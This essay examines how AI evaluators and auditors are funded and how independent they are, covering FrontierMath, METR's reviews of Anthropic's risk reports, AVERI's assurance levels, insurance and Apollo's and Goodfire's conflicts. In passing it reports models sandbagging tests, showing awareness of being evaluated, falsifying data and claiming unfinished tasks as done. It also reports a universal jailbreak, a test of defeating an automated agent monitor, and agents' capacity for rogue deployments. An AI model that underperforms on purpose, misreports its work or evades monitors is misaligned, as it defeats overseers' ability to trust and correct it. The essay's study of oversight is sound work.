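Laboratories also use outside testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no financial ties with three of them: METR, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gives credits to any assessor that needs them and does not regard the credits as an incentive, since assessors use them mainly for the tests. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time and says the payment does not depend on their conclusions.

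The companies can also point to unwelcome findings that they have publicised. In its 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack method that got past the model's safeguards on all the harmful cyber requests in the test. OpenAI also reported a result from Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised it was being tested. A company that wanted only reassurance could have left that number out. However, OpenAI had supplied the harmful requests for UK AISI's test, so the result did not show how the safeguards would handle requests that UK AISI chose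 itself.

OpenAI's broader answer is that each evaluation report should state the exact claim under test, the version of the model, the budget and the checks for misleading results. Readers could then judge the evidence themselves, and who paid for it would matter less. This is a good answer when a test's details can be public, but it helps less when the company has to keep the decisive evidence secret.

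The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a company's own employees can assess a model independently if they are separate enough from the team whose work they check. Anthropic tried a version of this in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published one review of this assessment by two other employees and another by METR. An internal reviewer can see more than most outsiders and may be blunter in private, but still works for the company that wants to release the model.

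Self-interest also offers some protection, because a laboratory that fools itself about a danger may later face lawsuits. Families have already sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots. The threat of lawsuits works best when the harm is quick and the victims are identifiable. It is a weak deterrent against risking a rare catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

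The Forum's list of fundamentals for outside assessment covers method, expertise, access and security. It does not include financial independence, although the Forum wants assessors to exercise independent judgement. The laboratories' case for funding this work therefore depends on contracts that keep the money from affecting it. An agreement between OpenAI and Epoch AI shows what can happen when the terms are poor.

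### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to measure the abilities of AI models. Epoch AI approached several possible funders, and OpenAI provided money and technical help in return for a good deal of control, which Epoch AI later described in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and OpenAI's consent to reveal who had paid.

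Epoch AI asked for that consent before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only in time for OpenAI to announce its new model, o3, that December. The Decoder reported that OpenAI advertised a score of 25.2 percent for o3, against a previous best of 2.0 percent. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, made the rest public. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. According to the post, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work and did not know about OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. In January 2025, Fortune covered the critics' reaction in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

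OpenAI was only partly to blame. Its contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the 50 reserved problems, The Decoder reported. The secrecy and OpenAI's access to the answers had made it impossible to tell whether the score was honest or inflated.

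The reserved problems were only a partial remedy. If a model's true success rate is 25.2 percent, the standard error of its score on 50 problems is √(0.252 × 0.748 ÷ 50), or about 6 percentage points, so chance alone could put the score between about 13 and 37 percent. Such a test would expose a model that had memorised the other answers, but it could easily miss an unfair advantage of 5 or 10 points. OpenAI would also receive the reserved questions, though not the solutions, and would still own them.

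Epoch AI has improved its disclosure. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish both. Its website now lists its main donors and clients, and says that when choosing partners it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. Epoch AI also found other funders for FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 for improvements, and Schmidt Sciences gave a grant for a pilot version built on unsolved problems. OpenAI is still a client, and in 2026 its contracts covered an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for verifying answers to the unsolved problems.

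Laboratory money helped create a valuable benchmark that Epoch AI might not otherwise have built on that scale. The damage came from terms that the two sides could easily have changed, by announcing the sponsor on the first day and withholding the solutions from it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report is a harder test, because in it the company had to judge whether its own models were safe enough. Anthropic gave several separate arguments that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It argued that its models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities", that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally was very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from most remaining problems.

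In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk in July to be low. It agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the private version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

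METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it seems. As models improve, the argument can no longer rely on their limited ability and would have to depend on safeguards and training, the parts METR trusted least.

The review was also "relatively lightweight", as Jurkovic and colleagues put it, and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, although the public had to rely on the company's goodwill.

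The report that METR criticised was candid in places, and acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, among other limitations. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, covers several embarrassing disclosures, including that AI agents had worked unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. In-house staff produced nearly all the evidence in the dispute, including much that hurt the company's case. They were less reliable at judging whether the evidence was good enough, and an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies pointed this out.

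The same disagreement has come up more than once. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

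For the November review, METR had far more access, including to extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. It published a fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers could not check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

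## The case for auditors funded by donations

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports without risking any income, because Anthropic does not pay it. The main argument for donations is that staff at an evaluator that takes no fees from a laboratory do not have to worry that harsh criticism will lose them next year's contract.

Donations can also pay for studies that no client would commission. A laboratory may buy a test of its own model, but it has little reason to fund research on the whole industry or research that could make its products look bad. METR's *Why donate?* describes donor-funded work of both kinds. In one project, METR found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. In another, a randomised trial, it found that experienced open-source developers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Because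 anyone can use such findings without paying for them, charities have much more reason than customers to fund them.

Apollo Research has provided an argument for this view, although it doesn't share it. Apollo wants outsiders to examine how laboratories train their models, because signs that a model is scheming against its developer could appear partway through training and disappear before release. But Apollo doubts that laboratories would buy such assessments to help with debugging, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Laboratories already work on the failures their own engineers understand best, and have the least reason to examine the cases where an outsider is most needed. Apollo also argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work. If Apollo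 is right about demand, that compensation will have to come from donors, governments, or laboratories required by law to pay.

A donor-funded evaluator can also write for the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four competitors: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied the most capable models these companies were using internally and asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. A public report on all four companies had no obvious buyer, though any of them might have hired someone to examine its own agents.

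Refusing fees does not by itself give an evaluator the right to publish. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* therefore says that readers should not regard METR as having "audited" either model. METR did not take payment from laboratories for evaluations then and still does not, so the greater openness of its recent work must come from better terms of access.

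Even with better terms, the laboratory keeps some control. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The investigators agreed their questions with OpenAI in advance and gave it the right to redact their report, though they wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope left out how the agents' behaviour arose during training, the stage that Apollo wants outsiders to examine.

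### METR's donors and its rules

In the post *FYI: METR is actively fundraising!*, Elizabeth Barnes explained why METR needs donors. Laboratories' arguments that their models are safe are becoming more complex and increasingly depend on details of how the company trained them. To judge these arguments, METR needs people who could otherwise work at a laboratory, so it has to compete with laboratories on pay. Barnes wrote that hiring was the main limit on METR's research, and that fundraising limited hiring to some degree.

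A reader who admired METR's work replied that it might still not be the best choice for individual donors, because it had shown it could raise money outside the AI safety community. METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR also names as supporters the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI, a government body. It does not name Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Some of its money comes through pooled funds, such as Longview's, and through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

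Besides barring gifts from laboratory employees, METR has broadened its statement about company money. Barnes wrote in the post that METR had not accepted payment from laboratories "for running evaluations", which left room for other kinds of payment. As of November 2026, METR says on its website that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain.

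However, METR does not count free model use as funding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens. It is hard to object to METR using free tokens to test the supplier's own model, since an auditor should not have to pay a company to inspect its product. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, where they replace money that donors would otherwise have to provide.

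Other organisations treat such gifts as donations. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists compute credits from companies as non-cash donations, including access to ChatGPT and Codex that MATS valued at $120,000 in March 2026. By that standard, METR does receive support from the companies it studies.

Free tokens probably give a company less influence than a fee would. METR cannot pay salaries with tokens, and it gets them from several competing companies, so a company that stopped supplying them would mainly disrupt METR's work on that company's own models. The amount also matters, but METR describes its free use only as "significant". It could remove much of the doubt by publishing the value of what each company provides. It could also use donations to buy the tokens it needs for general research, and accept free ones only for testing the provider's own models.

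A second objection is that donors, like clients, can withdraw their money. MATS listed about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, roughly 96 percent of it from Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures. MATS is a training programme, but an evaluator funded the same way would depend more on one donor than most consultants depend on any one client.

METR answers this objection by relying on "a wide range of independent donors". The policy is sensible, but its donor list gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether losing one donor would cripple the organization. Having many donors also helps less if they take advice from the same people or share a view of AI, because they might all stop giving for the same reason.

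A donor can threaten to leave, as a client can, but a donor with no stake in a laboratory gains nothing if its model passes. Donor funding is more likely to bias an auditor towards alarming results, yet METR has published some reassuring ones. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, and it concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment. These findings are evidence that METR does not simply write what worried donors want to hear, although nobody can know what it would have written with other funders.

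Like METR, the policy research institute AI Now refuses company money. It has accepted no corporate donations since it became independent in mid-2022, including from the technology industry it aims to hold accountable. But AI Now doesn't need access to unreleased models for its policy work, so it can stay independent of AI companies more easily than an evaluator can.

### AVERI

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is also funded by donations, but it mostly works on how auditing should develop. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, launched it in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits itself. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI was a think tank, and that existing accounting and testing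 firms or new start-ups could do the auditing.

In his announcement, *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that AVERI is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". But it planned to run some pilot audits to show that new methods can work, and to leave others to repeat them on a large scale.

This division of labour suits a charity. No single company has much reason to pay for a standard that would bind the whole industry, and a firm that sells audits would profit from standards that fit its own services. AVERI's staff helped write AEF-1, which Brundage considers an early "bronze standard", and they want a more demanding and detailed one to follow. AVERI also hopes to put informal pressure on auditors to do good work. In American financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has legal powers to do this. An organisation that competed with other auditors for clients would have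 a conflict of interest in judging them.

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker Halcyon Futures, the nonprofit Fathom and the investor Geoff Ralston, who also supports METR. No donor provides most of the money. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but unlike METR it accepts donations from their other employees. It also accepts credits for model use, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered by the launch and Microsoft has offered since. The objection to METR's free tokens therefore applies to AVERI too, although AVERI, as a think tank, probably depends less on them.

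Another of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in auditing. It sells insurance against AI risks and writes standards for AI companies. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer donated because it saw the value of audits for checking whether companies follow those standards. It has no obvious reason to want a particular laboratory to pass, but it would benefit if more companies needed audits and insurance.

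The same interest is present in AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and the product-testing firm UL Solutions, all of which could gain work or influence if laboratories adopted its proposals. Their expertise is a good reason to involve them, but being funded by donations does not make an organisation neutral about how much auditing is needed.

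### A test that hides the questions and the model

AVERI ran one of its pilots with Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 to address a problem that affects every evaluator, however it is funded. If evaluators send their test questions to a laboratory's model in the ordinary way, the laboratory can see the questions and could train future models on them. The laboratory could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but laboratories almost never do this.

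The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. AVERI and Google first approved the code that would run there. Google then sent in the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI sent in encrypted, unpublished safety questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The hardware produced cryptographic evidence that the enclave was running the agreed code. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. OpenMined, which wrote the software that coordinated the process, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither side could see what the other had put in.

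The protection was incomplete. MINT Research points out that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and that Google's own services signed and checked the evidence from the hardware. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust it on some points. The extra computing cost was less than 5 percent, and the main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review.

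AVERI took no compensation for the work. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score for the model. This was reasonable because the pilot's purpose was to demonstrate a method, but the public learned nothing from the pilot about whether Gemini was safe.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels describe the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an audit at the highest level could still conclude that a company's safeguards were terrible.

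The levels also reflect how much of the company an auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor might approve a company's flagship product and miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The company might change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Or it might protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

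The table summarises the levels. Each adds to the access of the one before, and the dates are the authors' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | When feasible | Rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Already | Disclosure of conflicts |
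| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | Varied income, disclosed terms, gaps between jobs at auditors and laboratories |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Payment from someone other than the company |
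| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

Suppose a company claims that no customer can use any of its AI systems to carry out a new kind of cyberattack. Checking this claim becomes harder at each successive level, because the auditor takes less on trust from the company.

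At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system, running private cyber tests with the safety filters on and off, trying some attacks of their own and reading an overview of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such an audit could find "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That would rule out dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policy and its documents. But a more skilful attacker might still succeed, and the auditor would know little about the company's other models.

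An AAL-2 auditor spends months on the claim and relies mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the laboratory's cyber tests to see whether staff ran them as described or chose only the flattering results. They remove the safeguards and look for signs inside the model that it is deliberately underperforming. They use a statistical "signature" to help confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are using. They read the release checklists and interview staff to learn whether anyone waived the cyber rules to meet a deadline. This auditor would catch sloppiness but could miss a system that the company had kept secret.

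At AAL-3, the auditor can test the word "any" in the claim because it can examine every model, including those used only by staff or built for one customer. Records of computing power help show whether the laboratory has secretly trained a large model. Automated monitoring looks for changes in how the models behave, and the audit's conclusion lapses if something important changes. The auditor would detect most concealment, but would still have to assume that nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

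An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be cheating skilfully, for example by running a hidden copy of the model for a favoured customer with the cyber safeguards removed. To find such a copy, several separate teams would inspect data centres without warning, check tamper-evident logs and take samples of hardware apart. Whistleblowers could earn a reward for reporting unrecorded computing power. In a podcast episode, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (2026), Brundage discussed protecting tests against deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Audits this strict could support a treaty between rival countries, which would have no reason to trust each other's companies.

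Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's Frontier Risk Report went beyond the usual scope of AAL-1 because it studied several companies' internal models and monitoring instead of one product. Nobody has shown that AAL-3 or AAL-4 is practical, and both would need cooperation that companies have not yet offered.

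The ban on payment by the company under review sensibly begins only at AAL-3. A short audit that relies on the company's own statements offers limited assurance whoever pays for it, but an audit meant to catch deliberate concealment loses much of its value if the company can end the auditor's income.

Donations would satisfy the AAL-3 rule, but donors would have to commit for years at a time. The authors loosely estimate that each AAL-3 or AAL-4 engagement could cost several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1. They do not recommend donations or any other single source of funding, but they wanted progress towards alternatives to direct payment by laboratories before the end of 2026.

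After the Gemini pilot, Brundage himself suggested other ways to finance auditing on a large scale, either through pooled funding from the industry or under a rule that companies under audit "can pay but not select" their auditor. He was most confident that auditors need an explicit policy on money. Without one, he thinks, they could gradually come to depend on the companies they audit and accept weak standards, as he believes happened in financial auditing.

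## The case for auditors paid by clients and backed by investors

Donations may not grow fast enough to pay for long, expensive audits of every laboratory. A company that charges for its work earns more income with each new client, and investors will pay for staff and software in advance if they expect more clients to follow.

In January 2026, Apollo Research left the nonprofit that had sponsored it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because demand for its evaluations and research was growing fast, and it expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand on a large scale. Two months earlier, it had written that evaluators should model themselves on larger, well-established industries.

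A company may also find hiring easier because it can offer shares to its staff. Having many clients could also protect its income, since a firm with 20 clients of equal size loses only 5 percent when one leaves. A client who pays for a poor report has a reason to complain or go elsewhere, while a donor may never read the report.

Some buyers would also want accurate reports. An insurer that covers an AI system, a bank that lets AI agents handle payments and a pension fund that owns shares in a laboratory could lose money by trusting a flattering one. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that independent verification could become a field of its own. Most expertise in the safety of frontier models is now inside the laboratories, and Freedman and Hadfield expect a market to draw engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers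 into outside verification. Andrew Freedman has a stake in the idea because he heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it and donates to AVERI.

### What investors have paid for

The table shows three companies that have raised money from investors. Only Apollo is mainly known for evaluating laboratories' models.

| Company | What it sells | Investment | Connection with laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
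| Apollo Research | Evaluations, and software that monitors coding agents | First round, January 2026, amount not announced | Tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| Goodfire | Interpretability research and software | $50 million in April 2025, $150 million in February 2026 | Became an assessor at OpenAI in November 2026 |
| AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) | A standard for AI agents, with insurance | $40 million, reported in September 2026 | Its standard covers agents, not how a laboratory behaves |

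The investments of known size total $240 million, all of which went to Goodfire and AIUC. Investors have shown they will fund safety tools and insurance, but there is much less evidence that they will fund audits of AI labs.

Even Apollo Research's investors were mainly funding a product. The venture firm 50Y led the round, with other investors including Juniper Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes grants. Apollo raised the money to expand its product work, and philanthropy still pays for part of its research and policy work. Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes the product, Watcher. Watcher checks each action a coding agent proposes against the user's request, blocks risky ones with a stated reason, and keeps a record for the customer's security team.

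Apollo Research was doing paid work long before it had investors. By May 2024, it had a contract with UK AISI to develop tests for deception, and it had tested OpenAI's service for customising models before OpenAI released it.

Apollo's change of legal form could have let investors profit from work that charities had funded. To avoid this, Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is due to spend its remaining funds on the same mission, for example by supporting research on evaluations.

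SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the February round, led by B Capital, valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Chowdhry (2026), in *Goodfire*, writes that the money would pay for research and the next version of the company's main product. Torrence reported for Bloomberg that Goodfire's total funding had reached $209 million. That is almost 28 times what AVERI had raised at its launch, but Goodfire's investors were not paying for independent audits.

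Accountancy firms might be able to enter this market without raising new capital, and they have so many other clients that no laboratory would dominate their income. Freedman and Hadfield count "major audit firms" among the organisations that already have much of the relevant expertise, alongside METR, Apollo and SecureBio. Audit firms probably do know how to gather evidence and check whether a company follows its own procedures. It is less clear that they can attack a model's safeguards or look for deception inside it, and they would probably have to hire specialists or work with an evaluator.

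### How an audit affects the price of insurance

An insurer sets a price by estimating how likely a claim is and how much the claim would cost. Suppose a business wants $10 million of cover for an AI agent, and the insurer estimates the chance of a full claim at 2 percent a year. The expected annual cost is $10 million × 0.02, or $200,000. If the insurer spends 60 cents of each dollar of premium on claims and keeps the rest for expenses, profit and bad years, it will charge $200,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $333,000 a year.

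If an audit convinces the insurer that the chance is only 1 percent, the premium falls by half, and the business could spend up to about $167,000 a year on the audit without being worse off. An unfavorable audit would raise the premium, and the insurer might refuse cover altogether. The insurer wants an accurate audit because it has to pay the claim if the auditor was too lenient.

AIUC is trying to build a business on this idea. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) lists data leaks, false answers and jailbreaks among the risks that go into the premium. Mark Neely, a consultant, thinks these premiums will discipline companies faster than government frameworks will, because a business will hesitate to use an agent that nobody will insure.

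Demand for this kind of cover could grow quickly. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that conventional policies were not designed for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming. In November the insurance broker Lockton warned that transactions by agents could change how insurers underwrite and price cover, because human safeguards are becoming less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). If an insurer can no longer count on an employee to catch an agent's mistakes, it needs other evidence that the agent is safe.

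However, insurers have a financial reason to prevent only the losses their policies cover. According to Neely, AIUC's premise is that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. An insurer whose policy stops at $10 million would pay only 5 percent of that. The uncovered loss would be far larger in a catastrophe that killed many people. Most of these policies would also protect businesses that use AI agents, so auditors would not have to examine how a laboratory trains its models or what it runs internally.

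A premium is also a poor substitute for a published report. It combines the agent's safety, the size of the policy and the insurer's willingness to take on risk in one number, so outsiders can't use it to work out what the auditor found.

For the largest risks, insurers and auditors may each be waiting for the other. Freedman and Hadfield write that a market for insuring frontier AI is difficult to build today because insurers have no trusted third-party assessments of catastrophic risk. Insurers would pay for audits reliable enough to use in setting prices, but someone else probably has to fund the work of making audits that reliable.

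### What a stock-market listing could change

Shareholders could become another source of demand for audits. When an AI laboratory lists on a stock exchange, the public buys shares based on what it publishes. American securities law makes the company liable for important false statements in its share offering document. The banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. Both therefore have a reason to seek an outside opinion on safety claims that could affect the share price. An ordinary financial audit covers only the accounts, so it would not assess how the models behave.

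Listing may also make it harder to keep an audit private. A listed American company generally cannot give important information to some investors and withhold it from others. If an audit was likely to move the share price, the company would probably have to publish the main findings before big shareholders could use them. Insurers and corporate customers, by contrast, can keep the audits they buy confidential.

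Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, and METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research bears on both the value of those shares and the risks of owning them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) calls the study the "pre-IPO assessment". But METR took no money from Anthropic, so the study better illustrates what investors might want than what they will pay for. Because of Anthropic's redactions, a buyer of shares would have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

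Shareholders are also imperfect representatives of the public. They can lose no more than they paid for their shares, but they keep the gains if a risky release succeeds. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company has a broader interest, because an AI disaster would damage its other investments too. Such funds are the shareholders most likely to press for a strict audit, but one laboratory may be too small a part of their holdings for them to try very hard.

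### Repeat business and advice to clients

Few companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that specialises in those models cannot have many large clients. For example, Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, names seven models whose system cards include Apollo's evaluations, and Apollo's own list of its 2025 assessments adds at least two more. Five of these nine models came from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. If every engagement were worth the same, Apollo would lose more than half of this work if it lost OpenAI. Its client base may be broader than these nine models suggest, since Apollo Research's *About Apollo* reports that the organisation ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025.

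Repeat business has not prevented awkward findings, and both Anthropic and OpenAI invited Apollo Research back after it reported problems with their models. In September 2025 Apollo found that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed in tests and showed strong awareness of being evaluated. In November it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, but concluded that the model was probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming.

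Apollo was still a nonprofit then, so its behaviour as a company is better evidence. In early December 2026, during a four-month pilot inside OpenAI, Apollo publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users. An evaluator that cared only about the next contract would have kept quiet. But one public complaint is not enough to tell how often a commercial evaluator softens a finding in private.

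Selling Watcher to ordinary businesses would make Apollo less dependent on laboratories, but it creates a different conflict of interest. Apollo will probably sell more monitoring software if companies believe that coding agents are dangerous, so it could be tempted to overstate the risks, whereas an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates may be tempted to understate them.

In September 2026 Apollo Research tested a product similar to its own Watcher. It tried to defeat Codex auto-review, OpenAI's automated check on its coding agent. A critical finding could help OpenAI fix its product while making Watcher look more attractive. Apollo runs its product team separately from its research, which should help, and it plans to do less of this outside testing and more work as an embedded evaluator.

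After the test, Apollo began helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it had found. This makes sense for safety because the people who broke a system often know best how to repair it. But if Apollo later has to decide whether the repair worked, it would be judging its own advice. Joint research can cause the same problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the current pilot builds on joint studies with OpenAI, including tests of training designed to prevent scheming. One of the pilot's questions is whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert human control.

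An evaluator could avoid much of this by refusing to assess any system it had helped to design or repair. That would be hard to sustain in a small field, where only a few people may understand a particular fault. A less restrictive rule would let the evaluator advise on repairs but require a different organisation to test them.

### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire's history combines most of these conflicts. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four assessors that would work inside OpenAI, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. Goodfire is examining OpenAI while Anthropic, a direct competitor, owns, or at least recently owned, part of Goodfire.

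OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to the company several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

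Anthropic's stake could affect Goodfire's judgement in two opposite ways. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might benefit if Goodfire found serious faults in OpenAI's models, but as a shareholder it also benefits when Goodfire wins business and keeps its clients happy. It would have profited directly if OpenAI had bought Goodfire. At $5 billion, each 1 percent of Goodfire that Anthropic still held would have been worth $50 million, compared with $12.5 million in February.

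Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, which both took part in Goodfire's February round, are also investors in Anthropic. Lightspeed led Anthropic's March 2025 funding round. The two firms' shares in Anthropic are probably worth far more than their shares in Goodfire. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic or these firms have tried to influence Goodfire's work. However, an auditor whose backers also own part of an OpenAI competitor would need strong protections before OpenAI, or anyone reading the audit report, could be comfortable with the arrangement.

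The possible sale may have given Goodfire a stronger reason to favour OpenAI. Its founders, staff and investors could all become much richer if OpenAI made another offer, and a harsh public report might make that less likely. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Refusing $5 billion is good evidence that the owners care about more than a quick sale, but they could still accept a later offer.

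AEF-1 would address only part of this. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the AI Evaluator Forum, points out that the standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not explicitly bar a competitor from doing so. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it. It is unclear from the public announcements whether the stake gives Anthropic any control.

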